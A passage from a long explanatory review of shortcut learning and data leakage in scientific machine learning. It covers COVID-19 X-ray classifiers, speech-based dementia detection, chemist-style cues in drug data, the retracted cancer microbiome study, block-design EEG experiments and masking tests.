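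The pneumonia data included patients with and without the disease from each hospital. In many datasets assembled early in the COVID-19 pandemic, however, the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) call this worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Because the source never conflicts with the diagnosis in such data, training does not penalise a network for relying on the source.

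DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind. Its 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negatives came from the NIH collection that Zech's team had used. They trained networks as published studies described, then tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The networks did very well on held-out images from the original sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones.

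Heatmaps of the images sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows that someone had drawn for publication, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To test whether the markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image also raised the network's score for COVID-19, because the shoulders tended to be there in the positive training images.

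The poor results in Spain had other possible explanations. Images in journals probably show unusually clear disease, while the Spanish images were labelled from laboratory tests and might include patients whose lungs looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained when they used simpler models.

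*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* (2021) describes networks trained to separate COVID-19 X-rays from normal ones, then tested with normal X-rays from a different collection. In one test, a network correctly identified 96% of the COVID-19 X-rays but none of the normal ones. It had apparently learned what one collection of normal X-rays looked like and labelled everything else COVID-19, including X-rays of healthy people.

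An external test exposed the problem in these cases, but DeGrave and colleagues found that it may not always do so, because some shortcuts could also work at a new hospital. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray will score above chance at both, even if it ignores signs of disease. The team showed that networks trained to recognise sex, or the direction in which the beam passed through the body, remained accurate at new hospitals. The difference in shoulder position was also present in both of their datasets.

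So the performance that remained in the Spanish test may also depend partly on cues. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of COVID-19, though they inferred this without measuring how much each shared cue contributed. Still, an external test is informative only if the cue is absent or behaves differently at the new site, which is why Pfungst learned so little from changing the questioner.

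The team also ran the experiment in reverse, training on the Spanish images. The networks again did well on images from the same dataset and badly on images from elsewhere. The Spanish images had looked safer because positives and negatives came from one region and a single research team had published both. But the negatives had come from one hospital and the positives from several, and from different years.

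DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". Hospitals mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

### A cue that nobody can crop out

Researchers can cover a marker or crop out an arrow, but they cannot do the same with an image's overall contrast and sharpness. These depend on the scanner and its software, and they also make disease visible.

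Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested for contrast and sharpness separately. They took 46,894 X-rays with no sign of disease, split them at random into two halves, and altered the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could therefore learn only about contrast. They trained another network on sharpness in the same way, then applied both to COVID-19 datasets not used to train either.

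The researchers first checked that the detectors did not respond to COVID-19 itself. They used images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals in the same months. Both detectors scored close to chance on these images, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.56, but scored 1.00 after the researchers added an artificial difference in contrast or sharpness.

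On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the contrast detector separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUC of 0.81 and the sharpness detector with an AUC of 0.84, although neither had learned anything about COVID-19. On three datasets compiled by medical institutions, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues then compared two ordinary COVID-19 classifiers. The one trained on COVIDx scored a perfect 1.00 on its own held-out images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three medical datasets. The one trained on the Henry Ford images scored only 0.78 on its own held-out images, but 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The detectors fell well short of the perfect score, so contrast and sharpness probably don't fully explain it, and COVIDx likely contains other cues.

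The Henry Ford result supports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases. They gave this advice in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, having found that better data made a large difference and new network designs made little.

### Diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from silence

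Speech recordings allow an unusually clean test of whether a model has learned the disease, because they contain stretches in which the patient says nothing. The Pitt corpus is the largest public collection of speech for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. In it, patients and healthy volunteers describe a drawing of a kitchen in which children are stealing cookies. Earlier work had reported accuracies of up to 94.2% on these recordings.

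Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, adapted a large pretrained speech network to the task, and it reached 97.2%. When they trained it on only the silences in the recordings, it reached 98.9%. Long pauses can be a real symptom of dementia, so the researchers joined the silent segments together and left out how long each had lasted.

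A network trained on the participants' voices still identified a participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time when tested on the interviewer's voice instead. In a comparable set of Mandarin recordings, the figure was 64.1%, and silence alone gave 57.3%.

The most likely cause is background noise that differed between the patients' recordings and the volunteers'. When Liu and colleagues filtered out steady noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on the full recordings. The same treatment hardly changed the results on the Mandarin recordings, so it had not simply destroyed useful information about speech. An accuracy of 82% is still respectable and close to what others achieve on cleaned versions of the corpus. The network could learn something about Alzheimer's disease, but the noise had added about fifteen points to its accuracy.

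*All I Hear is Noise* extends the test to five more clinical speech datasets. The researchers converted the recordings into acoustic measurements in three ways, one of which used a neural network, and then classified them with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The scores below are weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Each range covers the three kinds of measurement.

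| Dataset and condition | Speakers | Full recording | Non-speech only | Non-speech, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 15 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 |
| DAIC-WoZ, depression | 275 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 |

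TORGO fails most clearly, since the classifier did better without speech than with it under all three kinds of measurement. But the test set was a fifth of the speakers, about three people for TORGO, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. NeuroVoz is more worrying in a way, because its non-speech segments were nearly as informative as the full recordings until the researchers removed the noise, even though its creators report recording everyone in the same conditions with the same equipment.

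The depression result is hard to interpret because about three quarters of the participants were not depressed, and a classifier that called everybody healthy would score about 0.66. Classifiers using the full recordings scored barely higher, so there was little performance that a spurious cue could explain. The MDVR-KCL dataset largely passes the test, since its raw non-speech segments gave results near chance. One of the three kinds of measurement scored 0.87 on those segments after noise removal, but this may just reflect the small number of speakers.

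The fifth dataset, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so the researchers tried to predict where each recording was made. Predictions based on silence scored up to 0.89. This shows that the recording site strongly affects the sound, but not that any diagnostic model has used this information.

### Whether current models still do this

Newer medical systems often combine an image with a written question, and the question can also supply a cue. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. On questions about whether a finding was present, it was right 59.7% of the time because yes was the correct answer to that share of them.

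Two of the eight systems were language models that received only the question. One of them scored 55.3% overall, beating two of the systems that also received the X-ray. In one set of questions, every finding was present, so answering yes every time would have scored 100%. The same language model scored 91.8% on that set, higher than the three text-and-image models that used the X-ray.

Four systems did use the image. When the researchers swapped it for an X-ray from a patient with the opposite label, these systems changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers, when they should have changed all of them. Some of the unchanged answers may be ordinary errors, since a model that reads X-rays poorly will also misread the replacement. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, compared with 50% to 73% for the systems.

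Larger commercial models have shown the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks meant to require images or video. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their original accuracy on average, though they would have got some of that by guessing. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, without any X-rays, it beat every leading model they compared and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. This benchmark is as much at fault as the models, because its questions give away so many of the answers.

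In cancer research, a model may rely on a different property of the tumour from the one it is meant to predict. Pathologists would like to read biomarkers, such as gene mutations that guide treatment, from routine microscope images instead of ordering molecular tests. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) found in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that biomarkers in the training data depend strongly on one another, so models cannot isolate any single one. For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability, a sign that the tumour repairs its DNA badly. A model can predict the mutation by recognising the instability, but its predictions become unreliable when only one is present.

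The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that, in a study of more than 8,000 patient samples and four types of cancer, the networks' accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as high-grade breast cancers. For certain tasks, the networks were just over 80% accurate, while the tumour grade that a pathologist already assigns gave about 75% by itself. This comparison is easy to make and is a better measure of what the network adds than the 80% alone.

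### When the cue is medical information too

Microsatellite instability, unlike a metal token, is a real feature of the disease. Several of the cues in X-rays are also less arbitrary than they seem. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so a network that recognises a portable image has detected a real sign of how sick the patient is. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) lists portable imaging among the cues that misled COVID-19 models, but also notes that it is "highly correlated with severe disease". DeGrave made a similar concession about a network that infers a patient's age and uses it to predict the disease, which is more common in older people. "The shortcut is not wrong per se," he told the Allen School, but added that doctors would not expect it and could not see it happening.

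Whether such a feature counts as a cue depends on the task, as with the water behind the birds. If doctors want to predict which patients will need intensive care, the type of scanner is fair evidence. If they want a second opinion on whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, the type of scanner is a problem even when it predicts pneumonia accurately. The doctor already knows that the patient was too ill to leave the ward, and will count that fact twice if the model's answer also depends on it.

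A chest drain is a clear example of a cue that is medically meaningful but still harmful. Doctors insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose network detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 in images with a drain and 0.770 in images without one. Drains accompany treated pneumothorax at nearly every hospital, so an external test would not reveal that the model relies on them. But patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the model is least accurate for those who still need a diagnosis, such as new arrivals in the emergency department, as Zech and colleagues warned in 2018.

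Seeing this takes medical knowledge. A statistician can show that a network responds to drains, but has to ask a clinician when during treatment the drain goes in. The same applies to the tumour models. Dawood's team accept that models relying on correlated biomarkers may still be useful for screening or for deciding which patients to test first, but not for replacing the molecular test, because the choice of drug can depend on the mutation itself.

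Regulators have so far treated the problem mostly as a matter of bias. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices on 7 January 2025 (DLA Piper, *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance*, 2025), and *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in July 2026. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's concerns about bias include models over-trained to recognise particular features of images. A passage reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. That is worth doing for its own sake, but it could easily fail to reveal that a model relies on a cue such as the chest drain, which can mislead it as badly in men as in women.

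## What have models in chemistry, biology and neuroscience learned instead of the target?

Hans got his answers from people who already knew them. A model that predicts whether a molecule acts on a protein may do the same, because most molecules in public databases come from chemists who had a good idea of what the molecules would do. A laboratory that spends twenty years on one family of proteins tends to make recognisable molecules and test them on those proteins. A model that recognises the laboratory's work can then guess what a molecule does without having learned why molecules bind to proteins.

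### Recognising the chemist

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) tested this idea on ChEMBL, a public database of measurements from the chemical literature. The idea had bothered them since a meeting where an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and attributed them to the chemist Stuart Schreiber.

Their first model predicted a molecule's author from its structure. They had no record of who designed each molecule, so they credited it to everyone listed on the paper that reported it, including some biologists who had designed nothing. They kept the 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules. They represented each molecule as a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that records which small arrangements of neighbouring atoms it contains. The model used gradient boosting, the decision-tree method from the speech studies, rather than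 a neural network.

To make the test harder, the researchers split the molecules by scaffold, the central framework of rings, so that no scaffold appeared in both the training and the test data. The model's top prediction was one of the paper's authors for 27% of the test molecules, and at least one of its top five was correct for 60%. Five guesses based on how often each author appears would include a correct one for 0.15%. Some authors were hardly identifiable. The easiest to identify was Carrie Haskell-Luevano, whose ring-shaped molecules contain unusual amino acids, and the model ranked her first for 75.5% of her test molecules.

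The second model predicted whether a molecule was active against a given protein, which roughly means that a concentration of one micromolar or less is enough to produce an effect. It received the first model's 1,815 author probabilities and a code identifying the protein, but no fingerprint. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model on other information. They averaged the results over five ways of splitting the data.

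| Information the model received | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, fingerprint and protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

Average precision measures how well a model puts the active molecules near the top of its ranking. Random guessing scores about 0.25 because about a quarter of the molecules were active.

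The author probabilities were nearly as predictive as the fingerprint. The AUCs differed by 0.004, while each model's AUC varied by about 0.065 from split to split. The fingerprint led more clearly in average precision, but the author probabilities still achieved about five sixths of its improvement over guessing.

However, the fingerprint model was easy to match, because an AUC of 0.656 is poor. The protein code identifies a protein without describing its shape or chemistry, so neither model had the information to learn how a molecule fits into a binding site. A network given the protein's sequence or structure might learn chemistry that both models missed.

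The information in the author probabilities is also hard to identify, because the first model calculated them from the structure. Blevins and Quigley reconstructed parts of a fingerprint from the author probabilities alone, with a typical AUC of about 0.9, so the second model indirectly received a good deal of structural information. They conclude that style and chemistry are tightly entangled in public data. But the 1,815 probabilities may work as a compressed fingerprint, in which case similarity to 1,815 arbitrary groups of molecules might have worked just as well.

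The experiment also does not show that any drug-discovery model in use relies on chemists' styles. Testing activity models on molecules from authors absent from the training data would be a natural next step, comparable to Zech's experiment with the strength of the hospital cue. Blevins and Quigley recommend this test but do not report any results from it.

They also have a commercial interest in the answer. Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat* explains that they founded Leash Bio, a small drug-discovery company in Utah that generates its own training data. Evidence that public data mislead models makes this approach look better. Leash makes millions of molecules by combining building blocks, so a chemist's expectations about a particular molecule can't influence the result. The company has released its code and data for the author experiment,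 so others can check it.

Leash's own results suggest that removing the chemist's style doesn't solve the problem. In late 2024 the company ran a public contest using 133 million of its molecules, which it had tested against three proteins. The data had no chemist's style for models to learn, yet the winning entry did about as well as chance on test molecules whose building blocks and chemistry differed from those of the training molecules. This was a harsh test, since three proteins and one kind of library cover little of chemistry.

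### Predicting a material from its authors and date

Materials scientists have similar habits. Some laboratories name their materials after themselves, as with UiO-66, from the University of Oslo. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) looked for cues of this kind in five datasets, using three models for each. The direct model predicted a material's property from chemical descriptors, such as the average size of its atoms. The metadata model used the same descriptors to predict who had published the material, in which journal and in what year. The proxy model predicted the property from the metadata model's predictions alone.

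All three used gradient boosting again. Jablonka randomly split each dataset into ten parts and tested on each in turn, so materials from the same paper could appear in both the training and test data.

| Task | Entries | How the proxy model did |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a metal-organic framework, a porous crystal, is in the top 10% for heat stability | 3,131 | Accuracy 0.901, against 0.923 for the direct model |
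| Whether a framework survives the removal of its solvent | 2,179 | Accuracy 0.655, better than guessing but worse than the direct model |
| Whether a perovskite solar cell is in the top 10% for efficiency | 4,753 | Accuracy 0.900, against 0.899 for the direct model |
| The colour of light from molecules used in displays | 2,119 | Error between those of the direct model and of always predicting the average |
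| The capacity of a battery material | 33,701 | No better than always predicting the average |

The solar-cell models predicted whether a cell was in the top 10%, so a model that always answers "no" is right about 90% of the time. The proxy model matched the direct model almost exactly, but neither accuracy is evidence that the model learned anything, whether from chemistry or from authors. The same applies to heat stability, where the direct model beat "always no" by about 2.3 percentage points and the proxy model by about 0.1.

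Jablonka compared both models with a different baseline, one that answers "yes" at random for 10% of the materials. It is right when it says "no" to an ordinary material or "yes" to an exceptional one, which gives an expected accuracy of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Against 0.82, a score of 0.90 looks like real learning.

Jablonka warns that the results depend on the measure. For heat stability, the proxy model's success shrinks or disappears with other measures, or when the models predict a temperature instead of membership in the top 10%. For solar cells, the size of the effect also varies with the measure. The evidence for solvent removal is better, although the accuracy of 0.655 looks less impressive. The proxy model beat simple baselines on every measure he tried for that task, and it came close to the direct model in precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct.

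The result for light-emitting molecules helps address the concern that predicted bibliographic details carry hidden information about chemical structure. Jablonka also gave a proxy model the actual bibliographic details of each molecule, and it did about as well as with the predicted ones. Unlike a long list of predicted probabilities, a real name or year can't hide a compressed fingerprint of the molecule. For these molecules, knowing where the data came from does help to predict the answer, though less than knowing the chemistry.

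The battery dataset was the largest. Its metadata model identified researchers only moderately well, and the proxy model failed to predict capacity from that output. So a chemistry dataset gathered from many papers doesn't necessarily contain a useful cue of this kind.

A solar cell's publication year may reflect real progress, because researchers have learned to build better devices. A model that recognises recent materials could therefore predict the performance of cells already in the literature well. It would be much less useful to someone choosing a new composition, who needs to know which of next year's cells will work best.

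### Whether drug networks respond to the binding site

Both of these studies examined what a dataset would allow a model to learn, not what a particular network responds to. There was already some reason to distrust networks that predict how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Binding depends on both the molecule and the protein, but *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025), which Owl Posting quotes, notes that some such models do comparably well on a standard benchmark when given no information about the protein, or none about the molecule.

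In *ISAAC*, Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined three neural networks that predict whether a drug interacts with a protein. Each network receives the drug as a string of chemical symbols and the protein as a sequence of amino acids. The proteins were kinases, enzymes that many cancer drugs block. Biologists have mapped the pocket where drugs usually bind to kinases.

The researchers left the drug alone and altered some of the amino acids in the pocket, then altered the same number elsewhere in the protein. They either masked the chosen amino acids or replaced them with chemically similar ones. If a network has learned where drugs bind, the changes in the pocket should usually affect its output more. For each drug and protein, they took the median change in output over many alterations of each kind, and calculated

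score = |median change, pocket| / (|median change, pocket| + |median change, elsewhere|)

A score of 0.5 means that the two kinds of alteration had equal effects. The results below are averages over five training runs.

| Network | AUC | Score | Score with masking | Score with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
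| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

The network with the highest AUC, DeepDTA, responded more to changes outside the pocket. TAPB, the only network with a mechanism designed to focus on relevant parts of the protein, was also the only one to score above 0.5 overall. Someone choosing by AUC would pick DeepDTA and would not see this difference.

However, TAPB's advantage is less secure than it looks from the average. With masking, all three networks scored below 0.5. TAPB responded more to the pocket in 53.5% of cases on average, but this share varied considerably between training runs.

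The low scores may also partly reflect how the test works. Amino acids in the pocket tend to be next to one another in the sequence, while the randomly chosen ones were scattered along the protein. DeepDTA and DeepConvDTI process the sequence in short overlapping stretches, so scattered changes affect more of them. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of alterations but not their spacing. Using a median can also lower the score. If four alterations to the pocket shift the output by +2, +2, −2 and −2, the median is zero, and the network gets a low score despite responding strongly.

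It is still unknown what the networks use instead of the pocket. The standard split for this dataset assigns drug–protein pairs at random, so the same drugs and proteins can appear in both training and test pairs. A network could do well by learning which drugs bind to many kinases. The audit can't detect this because it never changes the drug. It also covers only one dataset, and only the 208 of 379 proteins for which the researchers could locate every amino acid of the pocket.

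### A cancer signature in empty data

Researchers can also create a cue while preparing the data, as appears to have happened on a large scale in a study of microbes in tumours.

Poore, Kopylova and colleagues searched for microbial DNA and RNA in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive of tumour data. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), they reported distinctive microbes in the tissue and blood of patients with most major types of cancer. Their gradient-boosting classifiers were mostly 95 to 100% accurate. These results suggested that a blood test for microbes might detect cancer and identify its type.

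Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because many of the microbes made no sense, including some that live only in the sea or in extreme environments. The most important microbe for recognising one type of adrenal cancer was Hepandensovirus. Steven Salzberg, the senior researcher on the critique, called it "a shrimp virus" in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024).

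Of 17,625 samples, 17,624 contained no trace of the virus, and the other contained two fragments. Before training their classifiers, Poore's team normalised the counts to remove differences between the laboratories that had processed the samples. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had the value 3.078874655 for this virus, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore find 90% of the adrenal tumours from this value alone, even though the raw count was zero in all of them.

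The same thing happened with other microbes. None of the 906 samples from patients with head and neck cancer contained the virus Mulikevirus. After normalisation, all 70 samples of normal tissue had lower values for it than any tumour, and the virus became the most important feature for telling tumour from normal tissue.

To test how well classifiers could perform using only these artificial values, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing a classifier could learn from. They then replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original team's code on 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes. The new classifiers identified a median of 94% of the tumours of each type and correctly rejected a median of 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, their AUC was at least as high as that of the original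 classifiers. This is an even cleaner test than training on the silences in speech recordings, because those silences can still contain a breath.

The raw counts were also wrong because they included human DNA. Poore's team had removed fragments that matched the human genome, but Gihawi and colleagues found that more than a million human fragments per sample remained. Poore's team then compared the remaining fragments with a database of microbial genomes. Some genomes in such databases contain mislabelled human DNA, so human fragments matched them and were counted as bacteria. In bladder cancer samples, the original study counted an average of 560,000 Streptococcus fragments, whereas the new analysis found 36.

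Gihawi and colleagues traced this error in one tumour. They compared its fragments with a database containing only Streptococcus genomes and found 1,434,287 matches, 98.1% of which also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to the database, so that human fragments could match that instead, only 10,792 Streptococcus matches remained.

The original team disputed both criticisms in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that they had never given the normalisation procedure the cancer types. When they trained classifiers separately on data from each of seven sequencing centres, the raw and normalised counts gave equivalent results within a centre, and the classifiers relied on similar microbes. They estimated that only about 1% of the genomes in their original databases contained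 human DNA. When they repeated their work with stricter removal of human fragments, they still found differences between cancers.

However, a normalisation procedure can make cancer types distinguishable even if it isn't given the cancer labels. Suppose one centre processed nearly all the samples of a rare cancer, and the correction for that centre adds 0.3 to every value. Zeros from that centre become 0.3 while zeros from other centres become other values, so a classifier can recognise the cancer by its centre. Nobody has established exactly what went wrong in this case. Gihawi and colleagues say they know an error was introduced because they have the data from before and after, but they don't know where it entered.

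The comparison within centres is the best part of the reply, because it suggests that the classifiers didn't need the artificial values to score highly. But if the raw counts were mostly mislabelled human DNA, a high score on them isn't evidence of microbes either. A small share of contaminated genomes can cause a very large error, because fragments from every patient can match a single stretch of human DNA in a bacterial genome.

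Nature retracted the paper in June 2024, four months after the reply appeared. According to the editors' notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, expert reviewers had considered both sides and found that some of the conclusions were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction. By then other papers had cited the study 610 times, and it had been key to founding the company Micronoma.

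The error also spread to more than a dozen other studies, which had downloaded the team's counts and reported further discoveries from them. One group had used the counts to predict patients' prognosis and response to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew that paper in *Retraction Note* after they reanalysed their data and could not reproduce the results. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* has since provided new counts for 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and confirmed that the old ones were often more than a thousand times too high.

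Tumours may still contain microbes. *The new microbiome on the block* points to decades of experimental evidence for them in at least some types of cancer. But low levels of microbes are hard to measure in samples full of human DNA, and the classifiers' near-perfect scores made the measurements look much better than they were.

### Brain recordings that revealed the time

An experiment can create a cue before anyone processes the data. For *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2017) recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) of six people while they looked at photographs of 40 categories of object, 50 per category. A neural network identified the category from the EEG about 83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Several later papers used these data, some to try to reconstruct what a person was seeing.

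The researchers had shown all the photographs of one category together, then all those of the next. EEG signals drift slowly as people tire and the contact between electrodes and skin changes, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever is on the screen. Because the team split the recordings into training and test sets at random, each test recording came from the same short block as many training recordings, and a network could identify the category by recognising the block.

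Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. They collected new recordings, some with the photographs in blocks and some with the categories mixed in random order. The networks did well on the blocks and failed on the mixed photographs. The researchers also relabelled the mixed recordings as though each stretch of time had contained a single category. The networks could learn these labels, which had nothing to do with what people had seen.

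The original team replied to an earlier version of the critique in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They reported an accuracy of about 50% on their original data, lower than in 2017 but still far above chance. They also tested whether networks could identify a block from recordings made while the screen was blank, and found accuracy at or near chance. They argued that Li and Johansen's long recording sessions had produced unusually strong drift.

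This reply is consistent with the 2017 data containing some real information about objects. But when each category is shown in its own block, nobody can fully separate what a person saw from when they saw it. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Li and Johansen's, therefore collected a much larger set of recordings in random order for *Object Classification from Randomized EEG Trials* (2021). One person saw 1,000 presentations from each of the 40 categories. The best accuracy was only slightly above chance, though the difference was statistically significant. EEG seems to contain some information about the category, but far less than the original score suggested.

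### Leakage, and how common it is

Machine-learning researchers call it leakage when a fault in preparing or splitting the data gives a model information about the answer. The normalised zeros are a likely example, and so is a random split that divides neighbouring EEG recordings between the training and test sets.

Leakage can make a model appear accurate on pure noise. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give a well-known example in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), using 50 samples with random labels and 5,000 random measurements. They pick the 100 measurements that correlate best with the labels across all 50 samples, and then divide the samples for testing. The estimated error averages about 3%, though the true error must be 50%. Some of the 5,000 measurements match the labels by luck, and the selection step finds them using the labels of the test samples as well. Selecting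 the measurements again within each training set removes this bias.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed such errors in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They gathered papers in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields and counted 294 affected studies in 17 fields. By 2024, their updated list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The list shows that the same mistakes occur in fields that have little else in common, but it includes only errors that somebody looked for and published, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all studies have the problem.

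They also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression, the simple method from the two-weight example. Kapoor and Narayanan traced this advantage to leakage, which in one paper came from filling in missing values using the training and test data together. When they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

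Their definition of leakage is broader than the one above. It includes faulty data preparation and duplicates shared between training and test data, but also test data that don't represent the cases scientists care about, and features that a model should not use. In one of their examples, a model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes blood-pressure medicine. The medicine is a cue, like the chest drain, and patients at a new hospital will take it too.

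A cue created by faulty data preparation is missing from new data. A new patient's sample doesn't come with a value that marks its cancer type, and new photographs don't come in blocks of fifty. Such a cue therefore has no practical value, even to someone who cares only about accurate predictions. A chemist's style, in contrast, may keep helping the model for as long as the same laboratories make the same kinds of molecule.

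The two problems also need different repairs. Someone with the raw data can often remove leakage by preparing or dividing them again, as Gihawi and colleagues did with the tumour samples. The chemist's style is part of the molecules, so reprocessing cannot remove it. In the EEG study, the fault lay in how the data were divided, but dividing them again could not fix it because each category had only one block, so the experimenters had to record new data.

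## Which controlled tests reveal a cue without opening the model?

Researchers found most of the cues described so far by changing the data and comparing the scores, which doesn't require understanding a network's weights. Laboratory scientists use a similar test when they repeat an experiment without an essential ingredient. If the experiment still works, something else must have produced the result. In *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, Chuang and Keiser (2018) proposed designing such control experiments for machine learning models used in science.

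### Hiding the target

Pfungst used blinders to block the cue he suspected. With medical images, blocking the target is often easier, because doctors know where the disease should be even when nobody knows where the cue is. Researchers cover that region and measure how well the model still performs. If the score falls to chance, the model depended on the hidden region. If the score stays high, something elsewhere in the image predicts the answer. Training on the silences in speech recordings was a test of this kind.

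In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) masked parts of 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, looking at five conditions. They used five versions of each X-ray: the whole image, only the lungs, everything except the lungs, and the last two again with a rectangle in place of the lungs' exact outline. The rectangle hides the lungs' shape, which would still be visible if only the lungs were blacked out. They trained separate networks on each version and tested them on all five.

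Networks given only the image area outside the rectangle reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. The margins of the images therefore contained more information about the diagnosis than those three facts.

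That result shows that a cue is available in the data. To test whether an ordinary network uses it, the team showed the covered versions to networks trained on whole X-rays. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images of only the lungs. With the exact outline, their lungs-only scores for three conditions were near or below chance.

A network trained on whole X-rays may do badly on an image of lungs against a black background simply because its training included no such images, so a low score doesn't show that it ignored the lungs. The sharp edge of the mask can also disturb the network's computations near the border. When Sourget and colleagues gradually widened the visible area, scores approached the original level only once it included a good margin around the lungs. The networks may therefore have used structures next to the lungs, some of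 them medically relevant. For example, the heart lies partly outside the lung outline, and an enlarged heart is one of the five conditions.

The researchers asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the images, to check how much legitimate evidence the masks had left. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which the exact mask had left visible. The test used only one reader, who lacked information a hospital would supply, but the result makes it unlikely that the networks relied mostly on ordinary signs of disease outside the lungs.

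The same test gave a reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise by looking at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The team used 1,345 photographs from the Chákṣu dataset.

| What the networks saw in training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
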